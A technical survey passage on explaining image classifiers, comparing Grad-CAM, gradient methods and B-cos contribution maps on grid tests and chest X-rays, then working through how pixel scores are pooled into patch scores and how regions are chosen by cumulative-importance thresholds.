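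This is indisputably the error that Draelos and Carin describe. But Rao and colleagues created it by giving each photograph its own head, which they acknowledge is not how typical networks work. In an unmodified ResNet-18, both photographs would contribute to the same pooled score, and Grad-CAM would be right to mark both copies. The failure should therefore be a concern for networks whose final layers treat positions differently, and much less of one for a standard ResNet.

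Input times gradient and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull at every layer, but this was almost guaranteed because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero, which makes the products zero too. Contribution maps from a B-cos network would pass for the same reason. DiFull can detect a wrong attribution, but as Rao and colleagues note, it can't show whether the scores inside the correct photograph are right.

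### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and gradient-based maps at the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes most comparisons unfair. Grad-CAM has to explain only the classification head, using feature maps that already separate objects fairly well, while the other methods have to explain the whole network. They therefore applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

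Grad-CAM located the right photograph well at the last layer of both networks and very poorly at early layers. The gradient-based methods also did poorly at the pixels, where positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last layer, input times gradient and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage evidently comes from being applied at the last layer, and HiResCAM, which is input times gradient at that layer, does nearly as well in this test.

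Rao and colleagues narrowed the gap further by blurring the pixel-level maps with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each score with a weighted average of nearby scores. On VGG11, integrated gradients at the input, blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide, located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they succeeded and failed on the same images more often.

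Each photograph in the grid measures 224 × 224 pixels, so a map blurred with a filter that wide can identify the right quarter of the grid but not much detail inside it. The improvement is still informative. Blurring can't create evidence about location, so the noisy pixel scores must already have contained it, with positive and negative scores cancelling out in the wrong places and adding up in the right one.

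On ResNet-18, smoothing helped integrated gradients but not input times gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected that BatchNorm was the cause, since ResNet-18 has it and VGG11 doesn't. BatchNorm centres its values on zero, which makes the sign of each contribution nearly arbitrary. The layer's biases then carry the information about whether a feature counts for or against the class. When they tested a VGG11 with BatchNorm, smoothing stopped helping there too. This result shows that biases can distort a map's locations as well as its total, which supports the decision to remove them from B-cos networks.

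Averages also hide variation between images. When Rao and colleagues sorted the maps from best to worst, most methods behaved consistently over the middle 90% of images but quite differently at the extremes. Every method did badly on some grids. Grad-CAM's worst maps highlighted other photographs that shared features with the target class, and in the ordinary game the network may have used those features.

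### Where B-cos maps stand

Böhle and colleagues report that B-cos maps outperformed post-hoc maps on every architecture they tested, both in quantitative measures and by eye. This is harder to do than with Grad-CAM, because a B-cos contribution map covers the whole network down to the pixels. At that level, Rao and colleagues found gradient-based maps of ordinary networks nearly useless on grids. However, the same research group designed both the B-cos networks and the grid pointing game, so comparisons by others are especially valuable.

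One objection to all grid tests is that classifiers aren't trained on four photographs pasted together, with unnatural edges between them and mismatched backgrounds. This probably matters little for a convolutional network that ends in pooling, because away from the edges it processes each photograph almost as it would alone, then averages the results. In a vision transformer, attention can mix all four photographs from the first layer onwards, so its behaviour on a grid may be a poor guide to its behaviour on a single picture. A good grid score also doesn't show that a map can separate an object from its own background, which is what most users want to know.

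### Chest X-rays

Tests on medical images don't need the pasting, because doctors can mark the diseased region in an ordinary scan. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks* (Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2025) compares B-cos maps with Grad-CAM on two collections. The first has 26,684 X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia or not. The second has 15,000 X-rays on which 17 radiologists drew boxes around up to 14 abnormalities. Because a patient can have several conditions at once, the researchers computed a separate B-cos map for every output.

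The first B-cos maps had a visible grid pattern. Kleinmann and colleagues trace it to strided convolutions, in which a filter moves two positions at a time to shrink the feature map. Such a filter samples the image too sparsely to represent fine detail, so the missed detail reappears as a false, coarser pattern that carries through into the contribution map. The same effect, called aliasing, produces moiré stripes in photographs of finely woven cloth.

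To fix this, the researchers moved the filter one position at a time, then shrank the result in a separate step that first removes the finest detail. For that step they tried BlurPool, which blurs the feature map, and ASAP, which filters out its high frequencies. Both made the attribution maps visibly cleaner.

They scored the maps against the doctors' boxes in two ways. Mean IoU (mIoU) measures the overlap between the boxes and the pixels whose positive score is at least half the map's maximum. Energy precision measures the share of the map's total positive score that falls inside a box. The table gives both as percentages for ResNet-50, averaged over 15 training runs.

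| X-rays and network | Energy precision, Grad-CAM | Energy precision, B-cos map | mIoU, Grad-CAM | mIoU, B-cos map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, standard | 16.3 | – | 4.4 | – |
| Pneumonia, B-cos | 17.6 | 24.1 | 17.3 | 4.7 |
| Pneumonia, B-cos with BlurPool | 14.8 | 20.1 | 15.7 | 10.6 |
| Pneumonia, B-cos with ASAP | 15.2 | 21.1 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| 14 abnormalities, standard | 9.4 | – | 9.2 | – |
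| 14 abnormalities, B-cos | 8.0 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| 14 abnormalities, B-cos with BlurPool | 8.5 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| 14 abnormalities, B-cos with ASAP | 8.9 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 5.2 |

In every B-cos network, Grad-CAM has the higher mIoU and the B-cos map has the higher energy precision. The same holds for the DenseNet and ConvNeXt versions the researchers tested.

The likely reason is the shape of the maps. A Grad-CAM map is a smooth blob, and a large area of it exceeds half the maximum. A B-cos map has a few very strong pixels and many weaker ones. If only 200 pixels exceed half the maximum, their IoU with a box of 10,000 pixels is at most 2%, even if all of them lie inside it. A blob that covers the whole box and an equal area outside it gets 50%. Energy precision doesn't penalise a map for being sparse, so it favours B-cos.

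Repairing the maps this way makes them cleaner but doesn't necessarily improve their localization, and it may make the network less accurate. On the pneumonia X-rays, BlurPool more than doubled the mIoU of the B-cos maps, from 4.7% to 10.6%, but lowered their energy precision from 24.1% to 20.1%. On the other collection, ASAP improved both measures slightly but reduced the network's mean average precision from 53.5% to 47.6%. The F1 score on the pneumonia images hardly changed.

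B-cos maps outperform Grad-CAM on energy precision but not on mIoU, so Kleinmann and colleagues' conclusion that they outperform Grad-CAM holds only for the first measure. Even on energy precision, the advantage is less clear over Grad-CAM on a standard network, which is the comparison a hospital would face. For pneumonia, the B-cos ResNet-50 scored 24.1% and Grad-CAM on the standard network scored 16.3%. For the 14 abnormalities, both scored 9.4%. With the small version of ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM on the standard network scored 14.9%, compared with 12.3% for the plain B-cos map and 14.6% for the BlurPool version.

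These precision figures are all low, but they can still be well above chance, because a uniform map would score roughly the share of the image that the boxes cover. High precision doesn't make a map readable. In a B-cos ConvNeXt trained on pneumonia, input times the ordinary gradient had higher precision than the contribution map (21.9% against 18.6%), but its mIoU was only 0.6%. Grad-CAM's mIoU could also vary a lot between training runs. In the ASAP version of that network, it averaged 11.5% with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, while the B-cos map's mIoU averaged 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

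The study also incidentally tests HiResCAM. On the standard ResNet-50, which ends in pooling, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM scored the same, as the proof implies. On the B-cos ResNet-50 for pneumonia, HiResCAM's energy precision was 20.5%, compared with 17.6% for Grad-CAM, probably because the cosine factors make the gradients differ from cell to cell.

None of these figures measures faithfulness, because a network may not rely on the region that the doctors marked. Draelos and Carin cite a network that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens in the X-rays. A faithful map of that network would highlight the tokens, so it would score close to zero against the doctors' marks.

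### A planted marker

In the experiment that Birchfield describes, every training photograph of a car had a white square in the corner. Grad-CAM's peak correctly fell on the square whenever it was present. The peak was also in that corner in 92% of test photographs without the square, which is harder to interpret. The plain gradient map's peak was there in 56% of them. A network trained without the square never produced a peak in the corner, even on photographs with the square, so the effect comes from what the network learned.

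Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour. Someone checking a classifier for hidden shortcuts often won't have an image that contains the trigger. Here Grad-CAM would have revealed the shortcut without one, so it was the more sensitive detector for that purpose.

But a map is supposed to explain the score for one particular image, and these images had nothing unusual in the corner. The peak looks like an error if it is taken to describe the photograph. A user could be misled into searching for an object that isn't there, or into selecting the corner as an important region and leaving out the animal or the car.

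The peak might still be correct, since a network can use the absence of something as evidence. If the missing square counts as evidence for "cat", the corner did affect the score. The plain gradient is easier to defend because it measures the score's sensitivity to changes in the image, and painting the corner white would presumably change the score whether or not a square is there now.

Which reading is right depends partly on how the end of the network pools each feature map into one number. If it takes the average, Grad-CAM is exact at that layer, and the corner cell did contribute more than any other. If it takes the maximum, only one cell per channel affects the score, and Grad-CAM's averaging can assign importance to cells that had no effect. Birchfield recorded the position of the peak but not its height, so even if the map was exact, the corner's contribution could have been very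 small. Replacing the corner of the unmarked photographs with ordinary background from other pictures, and measuring how much the score changes, would help decide between the two readings.

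## From pixel scores to patch scores

A program that crops an image, or passes only some of its tokens to a vision transformer, needs one score for all the pixels in each patch.

Combining pixels also reduces noise. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often find pixel-level maps "grainy", and that negative scores can be larger in magnitude than positive ones. It adds that grain isn't necessarily a fault. But *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which single-pixel scores are wrong. An artificial classifier takes two pixels and outputs 1 only when both equal 127. Changing either pixel sharply lowers the output, so both matter equally. Yet integrated gradients sometimes gives one of them a score of zero, because its scores also depend on how the classifier behaves far from the real image.

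Kapishnikov and colleagues found that totals over larger regions were more reliable. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" mixed positive and negative pixels, but the scores added up to a positive number around the cat and a negative one around the dog.

### Four ways to combine the scores

The table applies four common rules to two patches of four pixels each. Patch A has pixel scores (8, 0, 0, 0), and patch B has (3, 3, 3, 3).

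| Rule | Calculation | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add all the scores | 8 | 12 |
| Mean | Divide the sum by the number of pixels | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum | Take the highest score | 8 | 3 |
| Non-zero mean | Divide the sum by the number of non-zero pixels | 8 | 3 |

Patch B has the higher sum, which measures how much the whole patch counted, and the higher mean, which measures how much it counted per pixel. Patch A has the higher maximum, which depends only on the strongest pixel, and the higher non-zero mean, which averages only the pixels with non-zero scores, however few there are.

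When all patches are the same size, the sum and the mean rank them identically, because every sum is divided by the same number. The two rules can rank superpixels differently, because these are irregular patches that follow the colours and edges of a picture. For example, a superpixel of 100 pixels that each score 1 has a sum of 100 and a mean of 1, while one of 10 pixels that each score 5 has a sum of 50 and a mean of 5, so only the sum ranks the larger superpixel first. Reporting shares of the class score requires the sum, while the mean is better for finding the most important areas per pixel kept.

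The non-zero mean depends heavily on which scores are exactly zero. If the three zeros in patch A became 0.001, its score would fall from 8 to about 2, although the map would look the same. Grad-CAM maps contain many exact zeros because of ReLU, but B-cos maps contain few, so the non-zero mean of a B-cos patch would usually be close to its ordinary mean.

### Positive and negative scores

A B-cos map also requires a decision about negative scores. For a patch with the scores (6, 6, −5, −5), there are three obvious totals:

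- The **signed sum** is 2, the patch's net contribution to the class score.
- The **positive part** is 12, the amount of evidence in favour of the class, ignoring any evidence against it.
- The **absolute sum** is 22, the amount of evidence in either direction. A patch that counts strongly against the class can therefore rank first.

In a convolutional B-cos network, the signed sums of all the patches add up to the class score, as the pixel scores do, but the other two totals do not.

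They also let noise accumulate. Suppose a patch of 16 × 16 pixels contains only noise, with each pixel's score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signed sum will typically be within about 16 of zero, because most of the noise cancels out, but the positive scores alone will add up to about 102 and the absolute values to about 204. If the patch also contained real evidence worth 50, spread evenly over its pixels, the signed sum would average 50, but the sum of the positive scores would rise only to about 129. The patch with evidence would usually still rank higher, but its share of the total would be only about a quarter larger than that of a patch with only noise, which matters when shares decide how many patches to keep.

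It therefore makes sense to add the signed scores before discarding negative patch totals. This is also closer to Grad-CAM, whose ReLU removes negative values from cells that each cover hundreds of pixels. Removing negative pixels from a B-cos map before adding would treat the two methods differently.

### Coarse cells and fine pixels

Enlarging a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map, whose cells each cover 32 × 32 pixels, adds no information, and bilinear interpolation moves importance across patch borders. Suppose a single interior cell has a positive value and all the others are zero. If the patches match the cells exactly, the cell's own patch keeps 75% of the score horizontally and 75% vertically, or about 56% overall. The other 44% goes to the eight surrounding patches. Adding up the original cell values avoids this. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) does something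 similar with CAM, giving each candidate patch the value of the cell at its location. The method then goes through the patches from the highest value down and skips those that overlap too much with one already chosen.

When patches are smaller than a cell, all the patches in that cell get the same score unless the map is interpolated. A 32-pixel cell, for example, covers four of the 16-pixel patches that many vision transformers use. Interpolation gives higher scores to the patches nearest to other high-scoring cells, even though the original map has no information about which part of a cell matters more. In a single row of cells with the values 0, 8 and 6, the left half of the middle cell averages 6 after interpolation and the right half averages 7.5.

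The position of the patch grid can change the ranking too. Take a row of cells with the values

0, 10, 0, 6, 6, 0.

Patches that line up with the cells have the same values, so the patch scoring 10 comes first. If the patches are shifted by half a cell, each covers half of two neighbouring cells, and without interpolation their means are

5, 5, 3, 6, 3.

The top patch now lies between the two cells with the value 6. The new borders split the strongest cell between two patches, neither of which ranks first. Repeating the selection with a shifted grid takes little computation and shows whether a ranking depends on where the borders fall.

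B-cos maps have a score for every pixel, so patches can be any size without interpolation, but small patches may contain too few pixels for the noise to cancel out. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) smoothed signed input-times-gradient maps from a VGG19. In one grid of photographs, the original map for a dog highlighted both the dog and a wolf, but after smoothing with a filter 129 pixels wide, only the dog had positive scores. They suggest that the network may combine evidence over areas of limited size. The contributions of all the inputs to an output sum to that output, apart from biases, so totals over areas of about that size should be meaningful.

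Adding the scores in a patch smooths the map and should average out much of the fine grid pattern found in some B-cos maps. Blurring the map first reduces noise further but, like interpolation, moves scores across patch borders. Rao and colleagues found that this shift slightly lowered localization scores in their test with disconnected photographs. Pooling should work better on B-cos maps because B-cos networks lack the BatchNorm biases that kept blurring from helping in some conventional networks, but this still needs testing.

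### SPACE, a complete system

Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, use patch scores to find out which visual features a network relies on when it inspects factory products. They call these features concepts. Size matters in such images, since a small hole may be normal and a larger one a defect, so SPACE never enlarges or shrinks a patch. It works as follows:

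1. Compute a Grad-CAM map at the last convolutional layer for every image of the class.
2. Slice each image into n × n square windows.
3. Score each window by adding the map's values inside it and dividing by the number of pixels with a value above zero.
4. Rank the windows in each image and keep the top 10%. With 5 × 5 slicing, this is two or three of the 25 windows.
5. Repeat each kept window n times across and n times down, like a tile, to fill an image of the original size.
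6. Run the tiled images through the network and group those that produce similar activations. Each group is a concept.
7. Test each concept with TCAV, an existing method that finds the direction in a layer's activations separating the concept's images from random ones. The concept's importance is the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score.

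If S(a, b) is the Grad-CAM value of pixel (a, b), the score of window P in step 3 is

ψ(P) = Σ S(a, b) / (number of pixels in P with S(a, b) > 0), with the sum taken over P.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose this rule because it ranks patches with a few very important pixels above patches with many weaker ones. They argue that this makes the selection more robust to noisy maps and to the choice of patch size. The argument about patch size is convincing, because a small defect keeps its score however much zero-valued background surrounds it. But the rule is robust to noise only on smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's. On a grainy map that is mostly zero, a single stray pixel could move a window to the top of the ranking, as in patch A.

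The formula also needs adapting for signed maps. It divides the sum of all values by the number of positive pixels, so the patch (6, 6, −5, −5) would score 2/2 = 1, which is neither its mean (0.5) nor the mean of its positive pixels (6).

The researchers compared SPACE with ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into superpixels, pads them with grey and enlarges them to the size of the image. They trained three kinds of network ten times each on three sets of images and judged by eye whether each concept showed the defect that defined the class. The table gives the average share of concepts that did. For ACE, it uses the superpixel setting with the highest share.

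| Images and network | SPACE, 5 × 5 | SPACE, 8 × 8 | ACE, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked concrete, DenseNet-121 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Cracked concrete, ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cracked concrete, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Stained metal nuts, DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Stained metal nuts, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Stained metal nuts, VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
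| Marked leather, DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Marked leather, ResNet-18 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Marked leather, VGG-16 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

SPACE did better in every row, but it also found far fewer concepts on the nuts. With DenseNet-121 and 5 × 5 slicing, it found one concept per network, which always showed the stains. ACE found about ten, of which nearly four showed the stains. SPACE did better there because it returned fewer irrelevant concepts, even though it found fewer relevant ones. The two methods also differ in how they resize and group patches, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the patch score contributed.

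Slicing into 8 × 8 windows lowered the share for every network on the nuts and the leather. Posada-Moreno and colleagues warn that results suffer when windows are smaller than the features of interest. The finer slicing made little difference on the concrete, even though the 7 × 7 map that a ResNet-18 produces for those 210-pixel images has fewer values than there are windows. Cracks run across the whole picture, so a slightly misplaced window will often still contain part of one.

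A real factory case is better evidence that SPACE is useful. The researchers trained a network to detect tiny holes in cast metal parts, and it classified every test image correctly. SPACE found the holes, but also a yellow line along an edge and letters on the back of the part. A domain expert explained that the defective parts in the data had come from a different mould. The network could therefore get the right answer by recognising the mould, which would not help it with new parts. ACE found the yellow lines but no concept specific to the holes, which gave the false impression that the network used only the lines.

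### Scoring superpixels

Superpixels fit the shape of an object better than squares do, but their borders are based on the image rather than on what the network computes. Posada-Moreno and colleagues object that superpixels separate edges and cracks from their surroundings.

XRAI, the method that Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, reduces the problem by segmenting the image six times at different scales and expanding every segment by 5 pixels, so that both sides of an edge are included. It computes pixel scores with integrated gradients, averaging the results from a black and a white starting image so that dark pixels can count as much as bright ones. It then repeatedly adds the segment with the highest gain:

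gain = (sum of the signed scores of the segment's new pixels) / (number of new pixels).

New pixels are those that no chosen segment already covers. The segments overlap heavily, so without this condition XRAI could count the same pixels several times. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) points out that other attribution methods can replace integrated gradients in XRAI. A B-cos map would be a natural candidate because its scores are also signed and complete.

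Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues use a simpler score in *SWAG*. They take the absolute values of a Guided Backpropagation map and average them within each of about 300 superpixels. They also tried drawing the superpixels from the map instead of the picture's colours, so that the borders would separate important areas from unimportant ones. The table shows their deletion test on ImageNet, which measures the average probability of the class as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. Lower numbers are better.

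| Map | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| SWAG, superpixels from colours | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG, superpixels from the map | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Guided Backpropagation, single pixels | 0.051 | 0.074 |

Single pixels did best, but the order reversed when Hartley and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trained new ResNet-50 networks on what was left. On photographs of dogs, Guided Backpropagation then scored 0.435, Grad-CAM 0.344 and SWAG 0.320, where lower is again better. Simply removing pixels from the centre of the picture scored 0.393. Deleting scattered pixels probably disrupts the original network while leaving enough of the dog for a new one to learn from. This result favours patches for choosing regions that contain the evidence.

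Another of their checks shows a drawback of discarding signs. When they replaced Guided Backpropagation with plain gradients, SWAG scored 0.190 on ResNet-50, no better than the 0.188 it scored with an edge detector. On VGG16, plain gradients did better than the edge detector, 0.134 against 0.154. Averaging can't cancel noise once its signs are removed, so the quality of a patch score built from absolute values depends heavily on the original map.

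Using more superpixels improved the deletion results, but beyond 200 to 300 the maps became worse at locating whole objects.

### When patches overlap in meaning

All these rules score patches from one fixed map, so they can't account for what the other chosen patches already provide. If two patches contain the same evidence and the network needs only one, integrated gradients gives both the same score, and a ranking may select both before a patch with new evidence.

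Axiotis and colleagues therefore choose the square block with the largest sum, fix its pixels at their real values and recompute the map before choosing the next one. A block that only repeats the chosen evidence then scores zero. This requires a new set of gradient calculations for every block chosen.

Another option is to measure each patch's effect directly, without pixel scores. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for vibration signals from machines. It starts from SHAP, which scores an input by its average effect when added to every possible set of the other inputs. Sixteen separate inputs give 65,536 sets to consider, but grouping them into four patches reduces this to 16. SHEP's faster approximation considers only two cases for each patch, removing it and adding it, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of patches. Larger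 patches require less computation but make the explanation coarser.

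## Choosing regions by a threshold on cumulative importance

Ranking the patches does not determine how many to keep. One option is to keep the top-ranked patches until together they hold a fixed share of the total importance. The number of regions then varies from one, when a single patch is decisive, to many, when the evidence is spread across the image.

### The algorithm

The procedure starts with one signed score per patch, all for the same class. The patches must not overlap, or some pixels would count more than once toward the total.

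1. Set every negative patch score to zero.
2. Add up the remaining scores and divide each one by the total, so that the shares sum to 1. If the total is zero, no patch counted in favour of the class and there is nothing to select.
3. Sort the patches from the highest share to the lowest.
4. Add patches in that order and stop as soon as their combined share reaches τ.

If the sorted shares are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, the rule keeps the first k patches, where k is the smallest number for which

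p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ τ.

The running total on the left is the cumulative importance. The table shows it for eight patches whose scores add up to 100.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cumulative importance | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A τ of 0.5 keeps two patches, 0.8 keeps five and 0.9 keeps six. The five patches chosen at 0.8 hold 85% of the total because the rule adds whole patches. At 0.5 and 0.9, the running total exactly equals the threshold. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so a total that should equal 0.90 may be slightly lower, causing the program to add a seventh patch. A small tolerance in the comparison prevents this.

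The rule keeps the fewest patches whose combined importance reaches τ, because no k patches have a higher total than the k highest-scoring ones. It also never keeps more than a fraction τ of the patches, rounded up to a whole patch, because the average importance of the highest-scoring patches is at least the average over all patches.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) prepares Grad-CAM maps in much the same way. It removes negative values, enlarges the map and divides it by its total, then partitions it into square blocks, superpixels or, for brain scans, the 95 regions of an anatomical atlas. When regions differ in size, adding those with the highest sums first reaches τ with the fewest regions, while adding those with the highest scores per pixel first usually reaches it with the smallest area.

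The rule also assumes that the scores stay fixed during selection. Axiotis and colleagues recompute the map after choosing each block, which changes the remaining scores and therefore the total. A share of the original total would no longer measure how much importance such a method had selected.

### Other places to stop

The table compares the cumulative rule with three alternatives on the scores above, on eight equal scores, and on a list in which one patch dominates. The fraction-of-maximum rule keeps every patch that scores at least the stated fraction of the highest score.

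| Rule | 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 | Eight equal scores | 80, 10, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| τ = 0.8 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| τ = 0.9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 15% of the maximum | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 50% of the maximum | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Fixed number of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Everything above the largest gap | 1 | no gap | 1 |

A common threshold for Grad-CAM maps is a fraction of the map's maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% to draw boxes around objects. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) apply the same rule to patch scores from occlusion. They cover one patch at a time and score it by how far the image moves in a ranking of images by class score. Starting with four large patches, they keep those that reach a fraction δ of the highest patch score, then repeat the process inside them with smaller patches. They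 tried δ = 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, which would keep 5, 3, 1 and 1 of the eight patches in the first list.

This rule keeps only patches that are reasonably strong compared with the strongest, but together they may hold little of the total. The cumulative rule always reaches the chosen share of the total, but it may have to include weak patches to do so. Suppose the image in the first example also has 100 background patches with a score of 1 each. The total is now 200, so τ = 0.8 requires a sum of 160. The original eight patches add up to only 100, so the rule adds 60 background patches. The 15% rule still keeps the original eight, and the 50% rule still keeps three. Weak scores over a large background are therefore a serious problem for the cumulative rule, and noise can easily produce them.

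A fixed number or percentage of regions does not depend on the sizes of the scores. Posada-Moreno and colleagues keep the same percentage of windows in every image, which the user sets in advance. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* also selects patches in order of rank, without regard to the total score. A fixed number makes the amount of later computation predictable, which matters if another network has to process the chosen patches, but it gives an image with one decisive patch the same number of regions as an image with evidence everywhere.

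Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026), in *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, instead select regions using a gap in the ranked scores. Their network divides a picture into seven regions and learns how strongly each region influences the others. A region's score is the sum of its outgoing influences. When two consecutive scores differ by more than 0.2, the method keeps only the regions above the gap. This leaves three regions in one of their illustrations and one in another.

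Cutting at a gap separates patches with clearly different scores, whereas a cumulative threshold can fall between two patches that are almost equal. But many rankings decline smoothly. Behrad and colleagues found that the learned influences were nearly uniform on a collection of paintings, which would leave no clear gap. The size of the required gap also depends on the scale of the scores. In the first list, the largest gap is 0.10 if the scores are shares of the total and 0.33 if they are fractions of the maximum, so a minimum gap of 0.2 is met only in the second case.

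All these rules need only the map. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe another practice, looking for the smallest set of features that gives the correct classification, but this requires running the network on altered images.

### Ties

With τ = 0.7, the first example needs four patches, and two patches tie for fourth place with a score of 10. Either one brings the total to 75%. If the program takes whichever patch comes first in memory, the selection will usually be biased towards the top left of the image, for a reason unrelated to the network. With eight equal scores and τ = 0.8, the rule leaves out one patch even though it has the same score as the others.

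Exact ties are common in Grad-CAM maps when the patches are smaller than the cells and the map has not been interpolated. With four patches per cell, the threshold can keep three patches from a cell and drop the fourth. Including every patch that ties with the last one chosen avoids this arbitrary choice but can make the selection larger. In the example with τ = 0.7, this rule selects five patches, which hold 85% of the total importance. Interpolation also removes most ties, but it adds no information about the patches.

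### How normalisation changes the selection

Multiplying or dividing every score by the same positive number has no effect, since the total changes by the same factor. Subtracting a number does have an effect. Software often displays maps with min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value and then divides by the range. In the first example, subtracting the minimum of 5 gives

25, 15, 10, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0,

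which add up to 60. The first three now hold 50/60, or 83%, so τ = 0.8 keeps three patches instead of five. With eight equal scores, the subtraction turns every score into zero and the rule can't select anything.

Scaling a map so that its lowest value becomes zero does not affect many Grad-CAM maps, because ReLU has already set their lowest values to zero. It matters when every cell counts in favour of the class, for example when an object fills the picture. It is wrong for signed maps because it gives a positive score to patches that contributed nothing. For example, the scores 10, 5, 0, 0 and −10 become 20, 15, 10, 10 and 0. A threshold of τ = 0.8 selects two patches from the original scores but three from the scaled ones, and the third is one of the patches that contributed nothing.

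Subtracting a deliberately chosen amount can still be useful. In the example with 100 background patches, subtracting 1 from every score eliminates the background and brings the selection back from 68 patches to five. This assumes that a score of 1 represents no evidence, which needs support from a noise measurement or an untrained network. The lowest score in the image can't justify that assumption.

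Transforming the scores can change the selection too, even if their ranking stays the same. Squaring the scores in the first example reduces the selection at τ = 0.8 from five patches to three. Selecting a fixed number of top-ranked patches would give the same result before and after squaring, since it depends only on the ranking.

Dividing by the total also hides how strong the evidence was, just as rescaling a heatmap for display does. Scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 lead to the same selection as scores of 30, 20 and 15, so the rule would select regions even for a class that the network scores very low. Checking the class score or the unnormalised total first would prevent this. For heatmaps, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) proposes normalising over a large collection of natural images instead of one image at a time.

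### What the share is a share of

In a convolutional B-cos network, the signed patch scores add up to the class score, but they no longer do once the negative ones are set to zero. If the positive scores add up to P and the negative ones to −N, the class score is P − N, but the cumulative rule divides by P.

Suppose P is 100 and N is 60, so the class score is 40. At τ = 0.8, the chosen patches contribute at least 80, which is twice the class score. If N were zero, the same threshold would guarantee only 80% of the score. It is therefore accurate to say that the chosen regions hold 80% of the positive patch contributions, but not that they account for 80% of the prediction, unless there is no negative evidence.

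The positive total also depends on the patch size, because positive and negative pixel scores cancel within a patch. Four pixels with scores 6, 6, −5 and −5 have a positive total of 12 if each pixel is its own patch, but 2 if all four form a single patch. Two people who use the same map and the same τ but different patch sizes therefore take shares of different totals.

A given share of the class score doesn't correspond to the same share of the probability. With a thousand classes, a B-cos network subtracts about 6.9 from the class score before applying the sigmoid. A score of 10 then gives a probability of 96%, a score of 8 gives 75%, and a score of 5, half of the original, gives 13%. These figures don't predict what the network would output if someone removed the other patches, since that would also change the weights.

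The total of a Grad-CAM map has a comparable meaning only in certain architectures, such as networks that end in average pooling and one fully connected layer, where it is the sum of the positive cell contributions. In other networks, the total may have no meaning beyond being the sum of the map's values. Even in the networks where it does, Grad-CAM divides the score among cells of the last layer, whereas B-cos divides it among pixels. The same τ therefore isn't comparable between the two methods.

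In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues criticise thresholds on CAM maps as "often arbitrary" and redesign the end of the network so that each cell's value is its contribution to the class probability. The redesigned network computes class probabilities separately in every cell and gives each cell a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A cell's contribution is its class probability multiplied by its weight, and these contributions add up to the network's probability for the class. Since no contribution is negative, a τ of 0.8 would select cells that supply 80% of the predicted probability.

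Getting this exact total requires training the redesigned layer, even when the rest of the network is already trained, because the new output generally differs from that of the ordinary classifier. The maps also didn't necessarily score better on common tests. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the maps emphasised what distinguishes a class from similar ones and suppressed shared features, such as the torso of a dog. A variant that restores the shared features did better on the tests, but its values no longer add up to the probability.

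Their comparison of two dog breeds shows why negative scores complicate a cumulative share. For one photograph, the probability of "Siberian husky" was 1.9 percentage points higher than that of "Alaskan malamute". The five cells that most favoured the husky and the five that most favoured the malamute together gave a difference of 1.1 points, or 58% of the total. Adding more cells raised the share to 84% and then 95%. The five husky cells alone added up to 5.9 points, about three times the total difference. If signed scores were added in descending order, the running total would therefore rise far above 100% before the negative cells brought it back down, so an 80% threshold wouldn't identify a sensible stopping point.

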